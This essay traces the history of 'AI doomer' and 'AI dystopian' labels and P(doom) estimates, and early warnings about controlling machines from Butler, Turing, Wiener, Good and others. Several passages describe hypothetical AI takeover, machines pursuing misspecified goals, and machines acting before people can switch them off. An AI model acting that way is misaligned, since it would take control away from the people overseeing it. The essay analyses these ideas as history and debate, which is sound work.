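# AI Dystopians and Doomers: A History of Pessimism in the Debate over AI Risk

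## What people mean by an AI dystopian or doomer

"AI doomer" is a common and mostly unfriendly name for someone who thinks artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a disaster on that scale. "AI dystopian" is a rarer and vaguer name for someone who expects advanced AI to make the world much worse. Outsiders use both terms more than the people they describe, and the terms cover views that can have little in common. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP published by the South African broadcaster eNCA, lists both Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky under "the doomers". Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company that he co-founded after leaving its rival OpenAI. Yudkowsky is a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, and he wants companies like Anthropic to stop. In 2023 he wrote that the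 danger might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a line quoted in Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023).

### The labels

"Doomsayer" is the plainest of the words. Dictionary.com defines it as "a person who predicts impending misfortune or disaster", which leaves open how likely the disaster is and whether anyone can avert it. "Alarmist" adds the accusation that the speaker exaggerates. People who make this charge about AI usually have one of two reasons, and ArtsJournal's *Four Smart People Warn of the Threats of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gave both. Either they think general AI (a machine that matches people in all areas) is unlikely to come, or they think it will help us when it does. A critic can hold one of these views and reject the other.

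The most careful definition of "doomer" comes from people close to those who are called doomers. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, a page by volunteers and specialists who want AI to turn out well, defines a doomer as someone concerned about extinction or a comparable catastrophe from AI, and notes that the word is often an insult. It also reports that people have used "doomerism" for the belief that AI will put artists out of work, and even for the belief that AI will never amount to much. Outside the AI debate, "doomer" can mean anyone pessimistic about technology in general, which causes confusion because many AI doomers are optimistic about nearly every other technology.

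"AI dystopian" has no settled meaning, and no organised group goes by it. The magazine Skeptic used it in an essay on the fears of 2023, contrasting AI Dystopians with "AI Utopians" such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The essay described Yudkowsky as an AI Dystopian since at least 2008, but it also extended the term to the signatories of the pause letter, an open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month halt to training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control over civilisation, so a signature alone doesn't show which of these worried the signer. The essay recommended a paper from the Center for AI Safety as a calmer alternative. That paper names "rogue AIs" as one of its four main risks, and the same centre published the best-known one-sentence warning about extinction.

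### From oil wells to chatbots

The word "doomer" was in use before it was applied to AI. The etymologist Barry Popik found it on a message board about peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon reach its maximum and then fall, with ruinous effects. On 23 February 2005, a member half-jokingly ranked the board's best writers on a scale. Optimists expected no effects, moderates expected serious effects that people would survive, and doomers thought it was "all over for the human race". The word then described one position among people who shared a worry about oil. By 2007 Richard Heinberg, who wrote on oil depletion, was describing doomers to general readers as people who saw no hope of preserving modern civilisation in any recognisable form. He contrasted them with "techno-fixers", who expected conservation and new energy sources to get the world through the decline in oil.

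The word later spread to climate pessimists, and despair became the main part of its meaning. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew "the Doomer" as a man in his twenties who had given up. Grist (2020), an environmental news site, named "doomer" one of its words of the year and described the mindset as a belief that collapse is so near that trying to stop it is pointless. Climate scientists such as Michael Mann objected that there was still time to act.

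When people began applying the word to AI, it remained pejorative but mostly stopped implying fatalism. According to AISafety.info, fatalism is uncommon among people who fear AI, and even those who think humanity will probably fail believe it is worth trying. A poster on the oil forum had made a similar distinction in March 2005, telling a prolific author who called himself a doomer that he was "a fighter, not a doomer", since nobody who thought all effort futile would go to so much trouble. Critics blamed climate doomers for discouraging action, but critics of AI doomers mostly object that they want too much of it, in the form of regulation, delays or bans.

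The other term is P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(X) is the probability of X. The earliest known use of P(doom) is in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and the future of AI. The commenter, a sceptical programmer called Tim Tyler, was writing about all prophecies of the end, not AI in particular. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that doom sells. AI researchers and LessWrong's readers later adopted the term for their own estimates about AI, and it reached newspapers in 2023, after the release of GPT-4.

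P(doom) reached the wider public in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that drew more than 110 million views, and millions of people learned that experts routinely trade P(doom) estimates. Axios explained that inside a laboratory, a P(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, but to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

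A P(doom) is a subjective probability, a degree of belief. There is no scientific way to work out the odds, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* warns against reading inevitability into the word "doom", since a person who says 20% thinks the catastrophe will probably not happen. Stated figures run from zero to near certainty. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* treats this range as damning and compares it to cardiologists looking at the same scans and putting the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%.

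The comparison is only partly fair, because the cardiologists are all answering the same question, while people who give a P(doom) may not be. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King lists several things the term can refer to, including the probability that AI kills us within ten years, that it does so within two hundred, or that it kills us if somebody builds a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. The word "doom" is also ambiguous. *Disambiguating Doom* distinguishes the death of billions from the death of everyone, and both from the loss of most of the value the future might have held, which could happen without killing anyone.

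A reader's comment under King's essay shows how P(doom) figures can mislead. Alice says her P(doom) is 90%. She means that humans will very probably lose control of their future to AI, though she doesn't especially expect AI to kill them. Bob puts the chance of the same loss of control at 95%, but he takes "doom" to mean AI killing humans, so he gives his P(doom) as 5%. He adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob thinks humans will almost certainly stay in charge. Their forecasts are nearly the same, and they actually disagree about whether building AI is worth a future without human control. Confusion like this must account for some of the spread in published figures, though surely not all of it.

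### Claims that share a label

Even leaving numerical estimates aside, people are called doomers for several different claims. The mildest is that the risk of extinction is high enough to act on. According to AISafety.info, many AI researchers and several heads of AI companies say this. A much stronger claim is that extinction is likely, the view of Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group he founded. In *What the AI debate is really about*, Yglesias (2024) complained that talk of doomers hides how few people make the stronger claim. He pointed out that nobody calls people who want to regulate power stations "electricity doomers", although an unregulated electricity market would cause a great deal of pollution and death.

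Other claims do not involve extinction. Some people say that AI already does serious harm. Internet of Bugs' *AI Doomer Doublethink* lists disinformation, fake sexual images of real people, court filings that cite invented cases, and faulty facial recognition, though its author, a software blogger, considers himself a sceptic rather than a doomer. Others, including Amodei, warn that AI will eliminate many jobs. His interviewer, in a transcript from Singju Post (2025), put the forecast at half of entry-level white-collar jobs, which some press accounts changed to half of all white-collar jobs. Another fear is that AI will put too much power in too few hands. OpenAI was founded partly for this reason, as its backers did not trust Google with the technology.

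These claims rest on different evidence. Court records and police files can settle whether AI is hurting people now, while estimates of the probability of extinction depend on arguments about machines that nobody has built. A person may accept one claim and reject the rest. When one word covers them all, a weak argument for one seems to count against the others. King objects to the word "doomers" for this reason, arguing in an essay that it creates a single group that opponents can dismiss as soon as any member argues badly.

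Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, has proposed finer terms, listed on AISafety.info, that sort people by P(doom) alone. "AGI risk fractionalists" are below 2%, the "AGI-wary" between 2% and 20%, the "AGI-alarmed" between 20% and 80%, and the "AGI-grim" above 80% (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He treats how dangerous AGI is and whether to build it as partly separate questions, so he has another set of terms for what people want done about building it, but neither set has caught on.

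### Two questions that sort the debate better

Asking people whether AI will become very powerful soon, and whether the result will be good if nobody does anything special about it, is more informative than ranking them from pessimist to optimist, as newspapers usually do. These questions are close to the two grounds for the charge of alarmism. They also resemble a proposal from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)*, to split P(doom) into the probability of AGI and the probability of doom given AGI. If doom can come only through AGI, P(doom) is the product of the two. Someone who thinks AGI is unlikely (10%) but would probably be lethal (90%) then has the same P(doom), 9%, as someone who expects AGI (90%) and thinks it will probably go well (10% chance of doom). A list of P(doom) figures would not show this disagreement.

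| | Good result without special effort | Bad result without special effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Very powerful AI soon** | Booster | Pessimist |
| **No very powerful AI soon** | Calm sceptic | Present-harms critic |

Yudkowsky is the clearest pessimist. Boosters expect AI to be very powerful and very beneficial, and they promote it. Those who want AI as fast as possible, with little regulation, are called accelerationists. The investor Marc Andreessen is the best known of them.

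Present-harms critics hold that the damage AI does today matters most and that talk of superintelligence is mostly hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence and benefit the people selling AI. The blogger at Internet of Bugs is one, and the writer Cory Doctorow, who argues that AI's dominance is not inevitable (according to Salon, 2026), roughly fits too. Much of the political left shares the present-harms view, which Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues is a mistake. The article quotes a podcaster who responded to talk of advanced AI by asking what would happen if China developed time travel first.

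Calm sceptics expect AI to bring neither wonders nor ruin. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, an essay in Vox, describes their view that AI is "normal technology", important in the way electricity was, and that society will adapt to it. This view still calls for safety research and sensible rules, the ordinary care people take with any powerful technology. Skeptic makes a fuller case, arguing that evolution gave humans drives such as anger and ambition, which a machine doesn't need. It also argues that progress comes in small steps, so people will see trouble coming and have time to reprogram the machine. Its last objection is that doom stories assume engineers who are clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it.

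Pessimists reply that their argument never relied on AI having drives. In Yudkowsky's account, the AI neither hates nor loves anyone; it has a target, and people are made of atoms it can use for something else. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a system can pursue a goal effectively without wanting anything in the human sense. The sceptic's point about time depends on the speed of progress, and recent progress has made the bottom row of the table harder to defend. Axios reported that in the year to September 2026, AI made dramatic leaps in working on its own, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Those advances bear on the first question but do much less to settle the second.

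The table also shows how much pessimists and boosters have in common. An essay from the Social Science Research Council observes that both expect machines to surpass human intelligence but disagree about what follows. They can even want the same future. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) reviews a book that finds "perfect health, immortality" among Yudkowsky's hopes for humanity, and notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter, told Vice's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence* that halting technology altogether would be "a suicide recipe", because an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually wipe us out. He rejected the charge of Luddite scaremongering and called his work safety engineering, of the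 sort that put astronauts on the moon. A present-harms critic can reasonably feel that both sides believe the industry's claims about how powerful AI will become.

Several people don't fit the table well, Amodei least of all. Some in Silicon Valley see him as a "doomer" who wants to slow AI down and shut out the competition, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, quotes his response, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer." He says AI's benefits are urgent partly because his father died of an illness that became largely curable within a few years. He called himself one of the most bullish people on how fast AI will improve, and dismissed the argument that nobody can build it safely as "nonsense". In 2026 he nonetheless called for slowing down. He sides with the pessimists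 on the two questions, since he expects AI to become very powerful soon and doesn't trust it to turn out well without special effort. But he thinks that effort can succeed, and he sells AI. His explanation, in an essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), is that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain.

Altman is nearly as hard to classify. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* uses him as its first example of "AI panic marketing", citing remarks such as that the bad case is "lights out for all of us", while AFP's guide in eNCA places his company in a cautious middle. *Slopworld 2035* doesn't fit one category in the table either, because it reaches a doomer's ending from a present-harms critic's premises. In its scenario, AI stays dumber than people but ruins humanity anyway, because greedy and overconfident people put it in charge.

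### Three people and one safety measure

People who disagree widely about the risk can still work together. Suppose three people put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%, 15% and 95%, and a proposed safety measure would halve the risk. By their estimates, the measure would lower the risk by 2.5, 7.5 and 47.5 percentage points. With about eight billion people alive, even a reduction of 2.5 points means 200 million fewer expected deaths, so all three may well support the measure.

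Whether to build the technology at all depends on how much risk each person would accept for the sake of the benefits. Suppose all three would accept a risk of up to 10%. Without the measure, only the first would build. With it, the second would too, since that person's estimate of the risk would fall to 7.5%. The third's estimate would still be 47.5% and would have to be halved three more times to fall below 10%. Bensinger's scale labels the first two "AGI-wary", yet they disagree about whether to build without the measure. If the first person would accept a risk of only 1%, he would oppose building even with the measure, although few would call someone who puts the risk at 5% a doomer.

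The third person may also doubt that the measure halves the risk. Someone who estimates the risk at 95% probably believes that the usual tests and inspections will fail against a machine cleverer than the inspectors.

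## Early warnings about thinking machines, 1863 to 2000

Doubts about whether people could control an intelligent machine are older than computers. Between 1863 and 2000, a sheep farmer, a playwright, several mathematicians and two computer scientists voiced them. No organisation connected these people, though some had read their predecessors. They disagreed about what to do, and one of the most influential wanted such a machine built as soon as possible. Muehlhauser (2012), who then ran the research group that Yudkowsky had founded, drew up a timeline of the idea and found that it had no single author and changed gradually over many decades as people took it from one another.

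### Butler, Čapek and Turing

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter from a local sheep farmer, Samuel Butler. *Darwin Among the Machines* praised his generation's mechanical improvements and then applied Darwin's new theory to them. Butler argued that machines had developed from the lever and the pulley far faster than any animal had evolved, and that people improved them every year by keeping the best designs, much as breeders do with cattle. If this went on, people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler concluded that people should destroy every machine immediately.

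It is unclear how much of this Butler meant. Two years later, in the same newspaper, he argued nearly the opposite, that machines were extra limbs which made their owners more powerful. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has banned machinery. In *Mocking AI Panic*, Proudfoot (2015) reads the novel as ridicule of people who opposed machines. Other Victorians had similar ideas. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea, counts at least three authors who wrote at length about evolving, self-reproducing machines in the twenty years after 1860.

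Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". Its robots are artificial people, grown in a factory whose manager, Domin, promises that goods will become so cheap that nobody will have to work. Governments arm the robots, people stop having children, and the robots kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Čapek wrote in a London magazine in 1923 that he agreed with Domin that machines free people from drudgery, and with the builder that they demoralise people.

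Newspapers took up these fantasies when electronic computers appeared. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes newspapers of the late 1940s that expected "the controlled monster" to become "the monster in control". Maurice Wilkes, who built a computer at Cambridge, predicted that his machine might solve philosophical problems too complicated for the human mind. Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, discussed thinking machines in two talks in 1951. He noted that speakers on this subject usually offered "a grain of comfort" by assuring the audience that no machine could ever imitate some particular human quality, but he had no such comfort to offer. Once machines could think, he expected them to overtake us quickly, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.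 At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

Proudfoot and the Oxford University Press essay both present Turing as making fun of the panic. He mentioned *Erewhon* and compared the danger to the possibility that "the pig or the rat" might supersede us. The Oxford essay adds that he called the prospect "remote", though his full phrase, which Proudfoot gives, was "remote" but "not astronomically remote". He was surely enjoying himself, and the only precaution he mentioned was turning off the power at strategic moments, but he was also making an argument. People have stopped worrying about the pig and the rat, he said, because those animals' intelligence hardly increases, whereas "this new danger is much closer".

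### Wiener and the purpose we really desire

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave a warning that did not depend on machines becoming cleverer than people. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal *Science*, began with an optimistic popular belief he wanted to refute, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. People who believed this inferred that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, and so they had dismissed Butler.

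Wiener's evidence against this was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). A simple checkers program scores each possible move by giving fixed weights to factors like the number of pieces and how freely they can move, then plays the move with the highest score. The IBM program also went back over its past games and adjusted the weights to fit the ones it had won. After ten to twenty hours of practice it could beat its programmer, and its opponents found its tactics original. Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any such machine, but he argued that they might understand it too late. If a machine makes a thousand decisions a second and a person needs ten seconds to spot a mistake, the machine will have made ten thousand decisions before the person tries to turn it off.

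A switch also doesn't help someone who doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the nerves no longer report where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. He described a factory owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum output. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier, it has made so many unsaleable bottles that he goes bankrupt. In another example, a machine learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, since nobody can train it on real ones. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country's survival.

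Wiener concluded that when people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they must make sure beforehand that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". He found the same lesson in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. People who work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, still worry about giving a machine the wrong purpose.

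Wiener objected to the "naive assumption" that the faster people put new powers to use, the better, and he asked scientists to imagine where those powers might lead, but he did not propose a ban. He thought the brain would remain superior at some level for a long time. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a reporter asked him whether computers might get the upper hand over people. He agreed there was a danger, which he called "essentially intellectual laziness".

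### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, the man the checkers program had beaten, answered Wiener in *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, barring the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer has specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or deny that people have wills of their own.

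Samuel's claim that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true in the sense that a machine's behaviour follows from its program and its data, which Wiener never denied. But it is false if it means that the programmer knows what the machine will do, since Samuel's own program beat him using weights he hadn't chosen. His remark about subsidiary intentions doesn't help his argument, because making bottles that nobody will buy is a subsidiary intention that follows strictly from the order to maximise output. Samuel had a stronger case against anyone who expected machines to revolt like Čapek's robots, and Wiener had invited that reading by writing about genies and clever slaves. Samuel was also right that people remain responsible.

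A stock-market accident fits Wiener's account well. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes after a faulty software update on one of its servers revived disused code. The computers had no will of their own and did only what people had programmed them to do. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new software from the servers where it worked properly.

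IBM sold computers, so it had reason to calm the public. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 newspaper page with a headline about IBM experts denying that electronic brains threatened man's world. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he held this view for the rest of his career. In draft comments on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears largely unjustified. By 1981 computers had done much more good than harm. Yet in the same comments Samuel faulted Wiener for expecting too little of computers in the early 1950s, and conceded that recent progress in chips would have worried Wiener more.

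### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked on Turing's wartime code-breaking team, added the idea that machines might improve themselves. He gave an early version in a report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), where he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that it might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

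The best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Its argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
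5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step follows from the first two. The fourth needs a further assumption, because machines can keep getting better without getting better without limit. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each later machine takes half as long as the one before. Then any number of machines can be designed in less than four years. But if each design takes two years and brings half the improvement of the previous one, all the later machines together never add more than the first redesign did. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but the steps do not establish which case is real. Good (1962) had also noticed that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a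 much better one. He thought people could avoid this problem by letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

Good's proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as a book excerpt on Bookmate quotes it, is odd because people could trust the machine's advice only if it were already under control. The proviso is also easy to leave out, and without it the sentence reads more like an advertisement than a warning. Organism.earth's collection of quotes from Good omits it, ending the sentence at "the last invention that man need ever make".

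Good's paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In 1962 he had hoped that there would eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. He changed his mind in old age. In an autobiographical note of 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing the machines from taking over. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later built on his argument.

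### Forecasts that ran ahead of the machines

In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the century ended. Other prominent researchers also expected rapid progress. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, and his colleague Allen Newell had listed forecasts for the next ten years. Simon went further in 1965, predicting that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation.

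| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell: a computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which people had posed in the 1930s |
| Simon: machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed |
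| Minsky: the problem of creating AI is largely solved | Within a generation of 1967 | Missed |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Missed |

In 1970, *Life* magazine reported that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later denied having said so. The same article suggested that he was optimistic about the pace of AI but gloomy about where it led. It quoted him as saying that if computers ever got control we might never get it back, and that with luck they might keep us as pets.

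The forecasters had underestimated the abilities that people use without noticing. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) quoted the MIT researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser on how people recognise patterns. People do this constantly, often without knowing how, but a programmer had to spell out the method. In his 1981 comments, Samuel blamed the slow arrival of automatic factories on the same mistake, since hardly anyone had understood how much even menial work depends on vision.

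The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the missed forecasts in a broader attack on the field in the 1960s. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, defended Simon in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. In a chapter headed "Liars?", Papert considered whether Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties, and one heading in that chapter reads "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates". Yet Wiener had been more careful than Simon about chess. He only reported a guess by friends in the field that a machine would play master chess in 10 to 25 years, and a computer called Belle earned the American title of master in 1983.

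The missed dates counted against Good's warning as well as Simon's promises, because both assumed rapid progress. They are weak evidence about whether the machines the two men predicted would be safe. They are also poor evidence that something will never happen, since a computer did become the world's best chess player, thirty years late.

### Weizenbaum and the jobs machines should not have

Joseph Weizenbaum, another computer scientist at MIT, was a pessimist of a different kind. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out phrases from what people typed and returning them as questions. The program understood nothing, but his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Some psychiatrists proposed using such programs to treat patients.

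Their reaction disturbed him, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Simon and other leaders of the field held that people, like computers, process information, and that machines would eventually do whatever minds do. Weizenbaum doubted this, but his main argument didn't depend on that doubt. He argued that even if a computer could reach correct decisions as a judge or psychiatrist, it would reach them on grounds that no person should accept, because it had not lived a human life. He therefore opposed putting computers in roles that call for respect, understanding and love. He also objected to research with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee, unless it met a pressing need. One of his examples was speech recognition, which he feared would make it cheap to listen in on telephone calls.

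John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed the book under the title "An Unreasonable Book". He thought it moralistic and complained that its notion of an "obscene" use of computers was so vague that bureaucrats could use it to forbid whatever they liked. Moralising that is "both vehement and vague", he wrote, invites authoritarian abuse. He thought a computer therapist would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science could produce one that did.

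McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed about whether results are all that matters. McCarthy thought a cure by a machine was as good as any other, while Weizenbaum thought a patient who confided in a machine had lost something even if the patient felt better. McCarthy was right that Weizenbaum was vague, and Weizenbaum's rule could have stopped a good deal of useful work. Each man foresaw part of what happened with speech recognition. It now helps people who cannot type, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that American intelligence had used it to search recorded calls. Critics who focus on AI's present harms are closer to Weizenbaum than to Good, because Weizenbaum's complaint about ELIZA did not depend on predictions about future machines.

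### Joy and the "technofuturists"

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was an unlikely person to ask for less technology. His warning, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), appeared in *Wired*, a magazine that had celebrated the digital age for most of a decade. Joy traced his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil argue that people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book in which he predicted near immortality for humans. The passage that troubled Joy most described people who come to depend on machines for their decisions until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. On the next page he discovered that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy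 considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

Joy's own argument covered genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines out of molecules) as well as robots. He warned that all three could produce things that copy themselves, so one robot, unlike a bomb, could become many. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and secret knowledge, while the new technologies might require only knowledge, so a small group or a single person could cause a disaster. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by about 2030 as they were in 2000, enough to make Kurzweil's robots possible. He proposed "relinquishment", giving up research on technologies that replicate themselves. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that such technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course.

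Within weeks, John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied to Joy and named his camp in their title, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused Joy of tunnel vision, of seeing only the technology and none of the people around it. They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists had foreseen an apocalypse, but protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours had slowed nuclear power to a crawl. Genetically modified food, they added, had looked unstoppable only a year earlier, and now its makers faced boycotts. They also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial.

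Their case against robots has aged badly. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old. Their point about society has held up better, but it depends on a condition they did not state, that people can still respond after something goes wrong. Society restrained nuclear power partly because the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl frightened people but left them able to respond. Wiener warned about machines that do their damage before anyone can.

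The article is friendlier to Joy than its title suggests. Brown and Duguid compared him with Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells. They thought the two men's warnings had helped to prevent what the men predicted, and concluded that we should be grateful to Joy. The title of a longer version of their reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), does not mention "technofuturists". Later writers continued to sort people in the same way, and in 2018 the Oxford University Press essay placed Joy and the physicist Stephen Hawking among the "dystopians".

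Joy's sources held very different views of technology. Kurzweil looked forward to merging with machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy also quoted, expected robots to replace humanity eventually and suggested laws to keep them "nice" in the meantime. Kaczynski wanted to bring down industrial society. Joy, who insisted that he was not a Luddite, wanted scientists to give up a few lines of research.

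## How AI enthusiasts became AI pessimists, 2000 to 2014

The first organised AI pessimists came from a circle of transhumanists who had wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. On mailing lists in the 1990s, members of the circle discussed the "singularity", the point at which machines cleverer than people would make the future impossible to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the most impatient of them, co-founded an institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence. By about 2003 he had concluded that his early design for one would have killed everyone.

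### Full steam ahead

Yudkowsky got the idea of the singularity from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) he recalled reading Vinge's prediction that the world would "pass beyond our understanding" and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. In November 1996, aged 17, he announced *Staring Into the Singularity*, a web page whose "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. A month later a correspondent who claimed an IQ of 160, and who already found much of humanity annoying, asked how an AI with an IQ of 1,600 would keep from starting Armageddon. Yudkowsky mocked this as a failure of imagination and compared it to describing heaven by giving its dimensions in miles.

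In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) traced his enthusiasm to his childhood. His father used to say that under the present system the government would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. Yudkowsky grew up believing in a long battle between scientists and engineers and the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination and anaesthetics in childbirth. He distrusted anyone who said technology has risks as well as benefits, and in 2008 he still thought he had been partly right. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States spared 5,000 people a year from harmful medicines but harmed at least 20,000 by delaying good ones.

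Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology. Other enthusiasts claimed that defending against molecular machines would be easy. He thought this foolish, since nobody could even secure a computer network, and he realised that humanity might not survive. But he kept to his plans, and decided that people had to build superintelligent AI quickly, before the nanotechnology arrived.

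Yudkowsky wasn't worried about the AI because he assumed that smarter minds are more moral. He later recalled thinking that his own ethics rested on his intelligence and that nobody can explain a moral puzzle to a chimpanzee, so superintelligence had to imply "supermorality". In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructed a second argument, which was meant to hold even if this assumption was wrong. He had reasoned that if life has no meaning, all outcomes are equally valuable, so building a superintelligence does no harm. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to find it for 2,500 years and a superintelligence could find it for them, so building one is right.

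The argument leaves out the case Yudkowsky came to fear, in which human lives matter but the machine has no reason to care about them. He later realized he had assumed that what people mean by "right" is whatever would compel any possible mind to act.

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*, which proposed reaching the singularity through open-source AI, with a target date of 2010. A later note in the document described much of it as obsolete, because in July he and two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins, had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. That September a fellow transhumanist asked whether the Institute meant to do research on the singularity or to "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence."

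### The change of mind

Yudkowsky soon began to treat safety as part of the design. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the features that would make an AI benevolent, or "Friendly". He still regarded this as a precaution that a careful engineer would take just to be sure.

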